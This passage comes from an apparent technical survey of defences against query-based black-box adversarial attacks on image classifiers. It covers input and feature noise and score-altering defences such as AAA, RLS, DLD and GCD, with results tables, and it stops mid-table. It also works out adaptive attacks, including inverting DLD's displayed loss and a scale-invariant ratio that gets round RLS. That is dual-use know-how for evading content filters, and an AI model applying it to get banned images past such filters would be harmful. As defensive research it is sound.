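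BUZz did much better. An adversarial example has to fool eight classifiers, each with a different input transformation, into the same mistake, and the attacker's surrogate gets no usable label for an image that the system rejects. The eight-classifier version lost 17 points of clean accuracy. A version with two classifiers lost 8 points and gained 49 against the strongest attacker. Mahmood and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the rejection of suspicious images, so the result is little evidence that the transformations work by themselves.

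The surrogate attack needs only one query per attacked image, but collecting labels to train the surrogate takes many more. The training set doubles with each round of altered copies, so by the published procedure the strongest attacker collects labels for about 400,000 images and the weakest for about 4,000. A limit on queries per image would not stop either attacker, but a limit on queries per user might. The weakest attacker fooled even the undefended network on only about a fifth of the images.

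## Random noise added to inputs and internal features

An attacker can learn a fixed transformation because it does the same thing every time. A service can instead change each image at random, so that the same picture sent twice gets two slightly different sets of scores. Fu and colleagues describe the effect as a gap between the loss the attacker wants to know and the loss the attacker observes:

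$$L_{\text{observed}}(x) = L_{\text{real}}(t(x)),$$

where $t$ is a transformation that the service draws anew for each query. Like any change made before the prediction, this can cost some accuracy.

### Where the randomness comes from

One early defence resizes the image to a random size and places it at a random position in a larger frame, filling the rest with zeros. The network needs no retraining, though the larger frame takes longer to process. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that the defence lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 74.3%.

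BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) randomises the input much more heavily. It picks several transformations at random from a pool of a few dozen, including blurring, rotation, colour shifts and compression, and applies them in random order with random strengths. Because a single prediction would be unreliable, it transforms several copies of the image separately and combines the predictions.

The simplest method is to add a little random noise to every pixel value. Byun and colleagues do this with one line of code, as do Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The noise follows a normal distribution, usually with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about 2.5 or 5 brightness levels. In Byun and colleagues' tests, these two settings lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 75.5% and 73.9%. The accuracy of a small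 CIFAR-10 network fell from 91.3% to 90.6% and 87.6%.

Noise of 0.01 does little harm even though its ℓ2 norm over a 224-by-224 photograph is about 3.9, not far below the ℓ2 budget of 5 with which an attacker can nearly always fool such a network. The effects of random changes on the scores mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the scores the same way.

A defence can also add noise inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called features, to the next. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add noise to the features of one or more layers.

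### When noise misleads the attacker

Byun and colleagues illustrate the effect of input noise with an input that is a single number. The attacker compares the model's outputs at 1.000 and 1.001 to estimate the slope between them. If the service adds 0.08 to the first input and subtracts 0.03 from the second, the model evaluates 1.080 and 0.971 instead. The difference between the outputs then comes almost entirely from the noise, not from the attacker's step of 0.001.

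The noise misleads the attacker more often when it is large relative to the step's effect on the loss. Suppose a step lowers the loss by 0.01, and each reading of the loss has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker compares two readings, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.07. The step then appears to raise the loss about 44% of the time, so the attacker does little better than guessing.

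Averaging $M$ readings at each point divides the noise by $\sqrt{M}$. For a step that changes the loss by $\Delta$, with noise $\sigma$ per reading, the probability of getting the direction wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To cut the error from 44% to 5%, the attacker needs about 135 readings at each point, or 270 queries to judge a single step. But if the step changes the loss by 0.1, the error is only about 8% without any averaging. The number of readings needed grows with the square of $\sigma/\Delta$, so a step with ten times the effect needs a hundredth as many.

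An attacker who saves queries by storing the lowest loss so far may also store a reading that is low only because of the noise. Real improvements then look like failures until one gives a lower reading.

Qin and colleagues analyse attacks that estimate gradients. With $\nu$ for the size of the defender's noise and $\mu$ for the size of the attacker's test step, they prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to

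$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

The bound is 1.3 times its noise-free value if the noise is a tenth the size of the step, nearly 6 times if the two are equal, and about 230 times if the noise is ten times the size of the step. This fits the example above, but it doesn't guarantee the defender any protection, because the attack could succeed with far fewer queries than the upper bound. The result for random search has the same limitation, because it puts an upper limit on the probability that noise misleads the attacker, whereas a defender would want a minimum. If the attacker's step is itself random noise, that limit exceeds 100% once $\nu$ is more than half of $\mu$, so it gives no information about the probability.

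Nguyen and colleagues instead treat the loss as a straight line near the image. Their theorem gives a quantity that rises and falls with the probability of a wrong decision, and the same assumptions yield the probability itself:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\sigma_h}{\mu}\;\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the size of the noise on the features $h$, and the last fraction compares the loss's sensitivity to the features with its sensitivity to the pixels. For noise on the pixels, that fraction is 1, so noise as large as the attacker's step misleads the attacker about 30% of the time. This probability never exceeds 50%, however strong the noise.

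The fraction is the reason for putting noise inside the network. Noise mainly reduces accuracy on images that the network only just gets right, so the best layer for it is one where the loss reacts strongly to noise on images with plenty of margin. When Nguyen and colleagues measured this on a VGG19 network, the deeper layers gave more protection for the same drop in accuracy. The fraction also rose after they moved the images one step towards misclassification, which suggests that the noise becomes more disruptive as an attack progresses.

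### Tests against ordinary attacks

In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues compared input and feature noise under the same conditions. The table gives attack success rates for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. The attackers used standard settings and did not adapt their attacks to the noise.

| Network and defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
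| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: none | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise 0.01 | 0.78 | 96.3% | 46.6% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Input noise 0.02 | 3.44 | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 84.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet: none | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise 0.01 | 0.9 | 97.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Input noise 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
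| Feature noise | 0.2 | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |

On CIFAR-10, input noise of 0.01 cut Square Attack's success from 100% to 89.84% and Bandit's to 46.64%, and lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. Square's large changes stand out from the noise more than Bandit's small ones do. The noise had little effect on NES, perhaps because NES already averages over 30 random directions before each step on these images.

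Feature noise did better than input noise of 0.01 against every attack in the table except Bandit, and it lowered clean accuracy slightly less. The advantage depends on the network. Nguyen and colleagues ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, with both kinds of noise set to lower clean accuracy by about 2 points. On VGG19, accuracy under attack was 58.4% with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise, but on a ResNet-50 and two transformers the gap was 4 points or less. Dashtbani and colleagues had to tune the strength of the feature noise separately for each network, with values from 0.35 to 3.0. On VGG-16, feature noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.99 points and held Square to about 54%, while input noise of 0.02 did almost as well and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.51 points.

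Most of the successes come early. Dashtbani and colleagues report that, with input noise of 0.01 on the ResNet-18, Square succeeded on 76.1% of images within 1,000 queries and 86.4% within 10,000. In another test in the same paper, with the same noise and type of network, it succeeded on only 56.76% within 1,000 queries. That test used a different sample of images, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points, so all these figures are only a rough guide.

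Even the lower figure is bad for the defender. Successful attacks in that test took 48 queries on average, so more than half of them must have taken fewer than 100. An attacker limited to 100 queries could therefore have succeeded on at least 30% of the images without adapting the attack to the noise.

### Taking larger steps

Attackers can adapt to the noise without extra queries by making each change bigger. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of Square Attack's initial squares, using 1,000 queries per image against a transformer with input noise. Accuracy fell from 63.0% with squares covering 5% of the image, the usual setting, to 47.1% with squares covering 30%. Feature noise held up only slightly better, with accuracy falling from 63.9% to 51.9%. Larger squares didn't always help the attacker, since those covering 10% were less effective than those covering 5% or 30%.

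An attacker using NES can enlarge the test step used to estimate the gradient. When Qin and colleagues set the step to 0.01, the same size as the defender's noise, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%.

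Qin and colleagues also let the attacker choose the best combination of step size and number of readings. On a ResNet-50 with input noise of 0.02, Square then succeeded on 89.9% of ImageNet images, using 82 queries on average, compared with 77 on the undefended network. At the same noise level, Dashtbani and colleagues' untuned Square succeeded on 75.5% and averaged 179 queries. Larger squares probably account for most of the difference, because an average of 82 queries leaves little room for repeated readings. Bandit and SignHunter still failed on 53.6% and 31.4% of images after tuning, so a defender who tested only those two would greatly overestimate the noise's effectiveness.

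### Averaging repeated readings

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the averaging attack against input noise of 0.01. Averaging ten readings per step raised Square's success rate from 56.76% to 82.70%, but both attackers were allowed 1,000 steps, so the averaging attacker had 10,000 queries and the other had 1,000. Plain Square with 10,000 queries, a fairer comparison, succeeded on 86–90% of images, so averaging ten readings per step was no better than using the same queries for more steps. In a further test, 25 readings per step reached 97%, but 100 reached only 84%, presumably because they left too few steps.

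Two other groups found a clearer benefit from taking more readings per step with the total number of queries held constant. Qin and colleagues ran Square Attack on ImageNet with 10,000 queries and noise of 0.02. It succeeded on 64.7% of images with one reading per step, 80.0% with five and 82.9% with ten. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with input noise. Accuracy under attack fell from 52.9% with one reading to 42.0% with five and 35.0% with ten, even though ten readings per step left just 100 steps.

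Averaging didn't help NES, which already needs many queries for each step. At a fixed 10,000 queries on ImageNet, its failure rate rose from 76.2% with one reading to 78.1% with ten. When Qin and colleagues allowed ten times as many queries to cover the ten readings, its failure rate was still 69.1%. However, the step in these tests was only a twentieth the size of the noise, so a larger step would probably have helped more than averaging did.

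An attacker with a hundred queries who takes ten readings per step can take only ten steps. Making large changes and reading each result once would work better. Repeating only the readings that come out close would also save queries, but these tests repeat every reading.

Byun and colleagues argue that even unlimited averaging might not let an attacker overcome the noise, because the average score over many noisy copies of an image differs from the score of the clean image. Their example is the function $F(x) = x^{\mathsf T}x$, the sum of the squared pixel values. For an image with $d$ values, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each value raises the average by $d\sigma^2$. The objection is weaker than it seems, because in this example the error is the same for every image and cancels when the attacker subtracts one averaged score from another. The attacker also doesn't need the clean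 score, since the goal is to fool the service while it is adding noise.

Some defences average out the noise themselves. BaRT combines predictions for several randomly altered copies of the input before answering, and randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies. Qin and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker a more accurate reading from a single query, so they add noise only once per query, which makes the user's answer less stable.

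### Attackers who see only labels

Random noise added to the input or the features can change the predicted label, so it also affects attackers who see only the label. Byun and colleagues explain that the noise corrupts both the gradient estimate and the binary search in attacks such as HopSkipJump, which work at the class boundary.

Random noise can greatly improve accuracy under attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested SignFlip, a label-only attack that repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and flips the sign of some of its values. Under this attack, an undefended ResNet-50 had 20.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the inputs raised this to 85.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. Adding noise to the features raised it to 82.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points. A defence that alters only the scores left accuracy under attack at 20.4%.

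RayS, another label-only attack, was much harder to stop. It searches for the direction in which the class boundary is closest. For each new direction, the attacker makes one query at the best distance found so far, and uses more queries for a binary search only if the label is still wrong there. Nguyen and colleagues found that RayS did more damage than the score-based attacks even with noise in place, so hiding the scores and adding noise does not guarantee safety.

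### Sending the same image again

Against a randomized model, an attacker can resubmit the same image until the network misclassifies it, without needing scores or a search method. This doesn't work against a deterministic model. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". If the network classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ each time, the probability that it does so $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$, the chance of at least one error in 100 attempts is 63%. An attacker who has already moved the image close to the decision boundary needs far fewer attempts, because $p$ is lower there. With $p = 0.9$, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of an error.

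Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They compared the usual version, which draws new noise for every query, with one that always uses the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy fell with new noise but stayed constant with fixed noise. This happened even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

Lucky errors may also explain why Bandit succeeded more often against noisier inputs in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests. Doubling the input noise on CIFAR-10 raised its success rate from 46.6% to 54.9%, and also raised it on the other two CIFAR-10 networks they tested. More noise should make Bandit's search worse, but it also makes each of its thousands of queries more likely to be misclassified.

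Researchers disagree about whether an attack succeeds if the model errs only because of a chance draw of the noise. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) excludes such errors because its rules allow only one final attempt per original image. Nguyen and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that the randomised model gets wrong on average, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) likewise argues that a fair test must use the model's averaged output.

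The right rule for judging whether an attack succeeded depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs the filter to make only one mistake, but a picture meant for others to upload too must fool it reliably. A filter that stores past uploads could refuse exact repeats, but the attacker could slightly alter one pixel before each attempt.

### The dispute over randomness

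Supporters of random defences argue that noise makes every step of an attack take more effort, while demanding little of the defender. Critics reply that randomness adds little real robustness and makes defences harder to test. But most of their evidence comes from white-box attacks, and black-box attackers face different problems.

Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in three random defences, so that every query got the same noise. Under white-box attack, two of the defences were about as robust with fixed noise as they were originally. They attribute the robustness of randomized smoothing to combining several predictions, not to the randomness. The third defence adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. It kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between three patterns was enough to restore the 88%.

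This finding doesn't carry over to attackers who depend on queries. If the noise never changes, it cancels out of every comparison, and searching is as easy as on a deterministic model. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that randomness helps against query attacks, and their argument for avoiding it concerns white-box defences. Their point about resubmission does apply to query attackers, so a service has to weigh the slower search that randomness causes against the chance that a resubmitted input is misclassified by luck.

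Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that many random defences aren't random enough. They attacked five published defences without averaging repeated readings at each step, using smaller steps or more of them where needed, and succeeded on 96–100% of images. They defeated random resizing and padding on every image after 200 steps, whereas earlier researchers had used 1,000 steps with 30 readings each. A long series of small steps already averages out much of the randomness, which may also be why plain Square with 10,000 queries did as well as Square with ten readings per step.

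More randomness doesn't necessarily make a defence robust. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner built their own version of BaRT and tuned it for robustness on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 71% under the standard white-box averaging attack but 6% under a stronger one. Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, though this doesn't show how many queries a black-box attacker would need to find it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes more generally that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it.

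Gao and colleagues concede that random transformations "do make the attack harder" for someone with few queries and limited knowledge of the defence. Qin, Byun and Nguyen have this case in mind, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. But noise offers limited protection, because an attacker with more queries or better-chosen steps can recover much of the information it hides.

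Gao and colleagues also identify a trade-off that does apply to query attacks. To recover the accuracy lost to randomness, defenders often train the network further on randomly altered images until it gives nearly the same answer for every random draw. But once the answers no longer depend on the draw, the randomness no longer hinders the attacker. On Imagenette, with up to six of BaRT's transformations, this extra training brought clean accuracy above 90% but also brought white-box attack success close to 100%.

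Qin and colleagues recommend the same kind of training, but they use it so that the model can tolerate more noise, and they raised the level from 0.02 to 0.05. The share of CIFAR-10 images that survived the tuned Square Attack rose from 11.6% to 37.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, the share rose only from 10.1% to 14.6%, and clean accuracy fell by nearly 2 points.

None of the tests described here of noise against query attacks gives the attacker a surrogate model. Qin and colleagues leave out attacks that use one because the attacker would rarely have the service's training data. A transfer attack uses no feedback from the target model, so noise can't mislead it. Noise can only stop the finished image from fooling the model, and noise weak enough to preserve accuracy probably won't do that often.

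## Altering the confidence scores returned to the user

Noise added to the input or the features changes the scores only indirectly, and sometimes it changes the label too. A service can instead let the network classify the image as usual and alter the scores just before returning them. As long as the top class stays on top, users get the same labels as before and the defence costs no accuracy. Fu and colleagues write the effect on the attacker as

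$$L_{\text{observed}}(x) = D\big(L_{\text{real}}(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the margin loss and $D$ is a rule that the defender chooses.

Most of these defences alter the logits, the raw scores $z_i$ that a network computes before turning them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a difference of 5 makes it 148 times as probable. The margin loss is zero at the class boundary whether the attacker computes it from logits or probabilities, so either works for an attack. Losses in the examples below are differences between logits unless they are clearly probabilities.

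### Random noise on the scores

The simplest method is to add noise to the returned probabilities, as Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, proposed. If one class leads another by $\delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the two change places with probability

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

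Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ almost never overturns a lead of 0.65, but it overturns a lead of 0.1 about 24% of the time. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this noise cut the NES attack's success rate from 100% to 2%. With $\sigma = 0.01$, NES still succeeded on 73%. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analyses the same idea for weak noise.

Square Attack makes larger changes to the image than NES, and noise in the scores hinders it much less. When Javeri and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the logits of a ResNet-50, Square Attack still succeeded on 83.5% of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries. The noise also lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points, because it sometimes changed the predicted label.

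Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the model is unsure:

$$F_{\text{BD}}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max_i F_i(x) > \theta, \\ F(x) + v & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $F(x)$ is the list of probabilities, $v$ is random noise and $\theta$ is a threshold. Ordinary pictures mostly get confident answers, but an attack has to pass through uncertain ones. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Targeted NES dropped from 100% success to 8%, and targeted GenAttack from 100% to 0%. The noise can flip labels near the class boundary, where label-only attacks do most of their work, so boundary defence also hinders those attacks.

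The threshold of 0.3 leaves a gap, however. Two tied classes can each have a probability of up to 0.5, so an untargeted attacker may cross from one to the other without triggering the noise. A threshold of 0.7, which Aithal and Li use on CIFAR-10, closes the gap. In later comparisons, Javeri and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both list boundary defence among their baselines, but they describe it as noise on the logits and mention no threshold.

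### Making progress look like failure: AAA

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replace random noise with a fixed deception. Their defence, AAA, divides the possible losses into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the direction of the loss within each one. The simplest version, AAA-linear, uses the midpoint $c$ of the interval that contains the true loss:

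$$c = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau, \qquad D(L) = c - \alpha\,(L - c).$$

With the usual settings, $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, the interval from 0 to 6 has its midpoint at 3, so the service shows a true loss of 5 as 1 and one of 4 as 2. An attacker who has brought the true loss down from 5 to 4 sees the displayed loss rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. To make progress, the attacker needs a single change large enough to reach the next interval or, from the lowest interval, to flip the label.

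The service then has to find logits that produce the false loss. It does this with 100 small optimisation steps, which also steer the top probability towards a target $p^*$ that better reflects how often the model is right:

$$\min_z \; \big|L(z) - D(L)\big| + \beta\,\big|\max_i p_i(z) - p^*\big|.$$

The table shows accuracy under Square Attack. The ℓ∞ budgets are 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, both well below the common 12.75.

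| Network and defence | No attack | 100 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10: none | 94.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Input noise | 91.1% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| AAA-linear | 94.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet: none | 77.1% | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| Input noise | 75.3% | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| AAA-linear | 77.2% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

AAA almost completely stops the ordinary attack after the first hundred queries. On both networks, accuracy falls by about 14 points during those queries and by less than one point over the next 2,400.

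Chen and colleagues also tried QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogate models on the target's outputs and uses them to guide the search. Within 100 queries, it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% with AAA and to 13.5% without a defence. A surrogate can help find a useful change even when the returned scores are false.

### Attackers who switch direction

An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can simply look for changes that raise the displayed loss. In the CIFAR-10 test, this brought accuracy down from 81.4% to 57.3% within 100 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, which adds a wave to the true loss:

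$$D(L) = L - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(L - c)}{\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, the displayed loss moves in the opposite direction to the true loss over about 43% of each interval. An attacker who always minimises the displayed loss gets stuck in its dips, and one who always maximises it gets stuck on its peaks. At 100 queries, AAA-sine kept 78.3% accuracy against the ordinary attack and 76.4% against the strongest modified attack.

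Altering the confidence scores does not hold up against an attacker who alternates between minimising and maximising the displayed loss. Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both tested this method, which the second group calls the Pendulum attack. The attacker starts by minimising the loss and switches direction each time several queries in a row bring no improvement. This carries the search over each peak in the displayed loss and down the other side.

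The table shows how many more images the attacker fools by changing direction. All the rows are for Square Attack against AAA-sine.

| Source | Network and images | Query budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Javeri and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 13.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 2,500 | 14.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 15.6 |
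| Fu and colleagues | RegNet-Y, ImageNet | 2,500 | 20.2 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 35.6 |

The networks and settings differ, but it makes sense that the gain grows with the query budget, since a hundred queries allow only a few switches. Before each switch, the attacker uses up queries finding out that the search has stalled, 23 in a row in Fu and colleagues' version and 5 or 10 in Dashtbani and colleagues'.

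In the last row, Square's success rose from 45.80% to 81.42%, but its average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946. If the images that the ordinary attack fools remain just as easy, the additional ones took about 6,600 queries each on average. A limit of 1,000 queries would then prevent most of the gain on this network. On ViT-B/16, a network of a different design, however, switching still raised Square's success from 26.7% to 40.5% within 1,000 queries. AAA-sine still helps with that limit, but tests with the ordinary attack make it look considerably stronger than it is.

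### Random scaling: RLS

Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by the same random number, which the service draws anew for every query:

$$z' = m z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal{U}(a, b).$$

Because $m$ is positive, the classes stay in the same order. The ratio between any two probabilities changes to

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", a margin of 0.65. With $m = 0.5$, the attacker sees a margin of about 0.34. A useful change then brings the true probabilities to 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, but this time the service draws $m = 2$ and the displayed margin is 0.86, so the change looks like a serious setback.

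The usual ranges for $m$ are 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, $m$ is typically in the hundreds, so nearly every answer gives the top class a probability of almost exactly 1. A user who receives probabilities then learns little more than the label.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the wider range held ordinary Square to 44.5% success within 1,000 queries and 46.2% within 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues take the small increase as a sign of robustness. But their averaging attack, with 25 readings per step, reached 75.7% against the same defence, using 889 queries on average. Ordinary Square had therefore stalled on images that a better attack could still break. NES, which already combines many queries for each step, succeeded on 73.0% without adaptation, though it needed 1,389 queries on average. These results make ordinary Square a poor test of RLS against attackers with thousands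 of queries.

RLS also has a weakness that averaging doesn't exploit. Since a single random number scales all the logits, it cancels out of the ratio

$$R = \frac{\log(p_{\text{cat}}/p_{\text{dog}})}{\log(p_{\text{cat}}/p_{\text{fox}})}.$$

In the example, $R$ falls from 0.60 to 0.52 whatever values of $m$ the service draws, and it reaches zero exactly when cat and dog tie. An attacker could avoid the randomness without repeating any query by minimising this ratio instead of the margin. This should work if the service returns the scaled logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume, or probabilities that are precise enough. It fails when $m$ is so large that the smaller probabilities round to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but not this attack, so their results probably overstate how well RLS protects a service that returns logits.

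### A broken loss curve: DLD

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to stop attackers who switch direction. As in AAA, the rule divides the losses into intervals of length $\tau$. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval and $r = L - b$ is the position within it, then

$$D(L) = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r & \text{if } r/\tau \in S, \\ b + h\tau - h\,r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

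The set $S$ consists of narrow bands that together cover half of the interval. The displayed loss moves with the true loss inside a band and in the opposite direction outside the bands. With $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, each band is only 0.12 wide, so a small step can move the true loss into or out of a band.

| True loss | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
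| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.64 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.64 | 2.50 |

An attacker who moves from a true loss of 4.9 to 4.0 sees the displayed loss drop from 5.23 to 0.60 and keeps the change. Any further progress within the interval raises the displayed loss above 0.60, so the attacker rejects it. Maximising the displayed loss instead doesn't help, because the images with the highest displayed losses really are far from the boundary.

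Fu and colleagues prove a limit for a version that chooses between the two rules at random. If each step changes the loss by less than $\epsilon$, and the original image has a margin of at least $\tau$, the ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries, where $p$ is the chance of the first rule. For $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is about 3%. With steps of up to 3 it is 50%. Square's early steps are large and many images start with smaller margins, so the limit says little about Square.

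The next table gives accuracy under attack on ImageNet with 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. "Exploring" means accepting a worse image half the time, and "annealing" means accepting worse images often at first and less often later. The first five rows are for WideResNet-50.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
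| Switching | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Exploring | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Lowest | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Lowest, RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| Lowest, MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 40.6% | 81.4% |

DLD clearly withstands switching better than AAA does. But the table doesn't support Fu and colleagues' comparison of DLD's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, to a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which neither attacker nor defender can do better. The annealing attack that produced this figure leaves the undefended WideResNet-50 at 58.1%, so DLD adds less than three points. In a further test with an ℓ2 budget, annealing left MaxViT-T at 81.6% without a defence and 81.5% with DLD.

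The attack's settings help explain why it does so poorly. The attacker accepts a change that raises the loss by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per query. After 500 queries, $T$ is still about 5.6, and the attacker accepts 84% of the changes that raise the loss by 1. The search is therefore close to a random walk for much of the query budget. Fu and colleagues chose these settings to favour the attacker, but an attack better suited to DLD could well do more damage.

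There is an obvious candidate. The two rules never give the same displayed loss: within an interval, one always gives values above $b + h\tau$ and the other never does. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell which rule applied and undo it:

$$L = \begin{cases} b + (s - h\tau)/(1-h) & \text{if } s > h\tau, \\ b + (h\tau - s)/h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the displayed loss minus $b$. A displayed loss of 5.23 gives back 4.9, and 0.30 gives back 5.0. The attacker doesn't need to know $S$ and spends no extra queries. With precise scores, ordinary Square should then do as well as on an undefended network, although coarse rounding of the scores would interfere.

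Fu and colleagues considered a similar attack, but only on the random version. The attacker repeats a query until both possible answers appear, which takes three queries on average when the answers are equally likely (the paper gives five). They recommend the deterministic version for this reason, but did not test whether an attacker could invert it. Keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret would be a weak protection, since both are fixed and an attacker could probably estimate them by moving gradually from one image to another and watching where the displayed loss jumps.

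### Steering the gradient: GCD

Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), by Javeri and colleagues, uses the model itself to work out which scores would mislead the attacker. The service looks for a probability vector $\tilde{y}$ close to the true one, $\hat{y}$, for which the displayed loss $\tilde{f}$ has a gradient pointing as far as possible away from that of the true loss $f$:

$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; \langle \nabla_x f(x), \nabla_x \tilde{f}(x) \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{y} - \tilde{y}\|_1 \leq \xi.$$

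The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. To solve this approximately, the service needs the Jacobian $J$, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value. It computes a target direction for the slopes of the displayed loss with respect to the logits,

$$-J^{\mathsf T} J\, \nabla_z f,$$

and picks probabilities that bring those slopes as close to it as the distortion limit allows. On ImageNet it changes only 20 of the 1,000 classes, to save time. If the top class changes by accident, the service restores it.

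In tests with 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, GCD did best against most attacks. The table gives success rates for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Defence | Square | SignHunter | Bandit |
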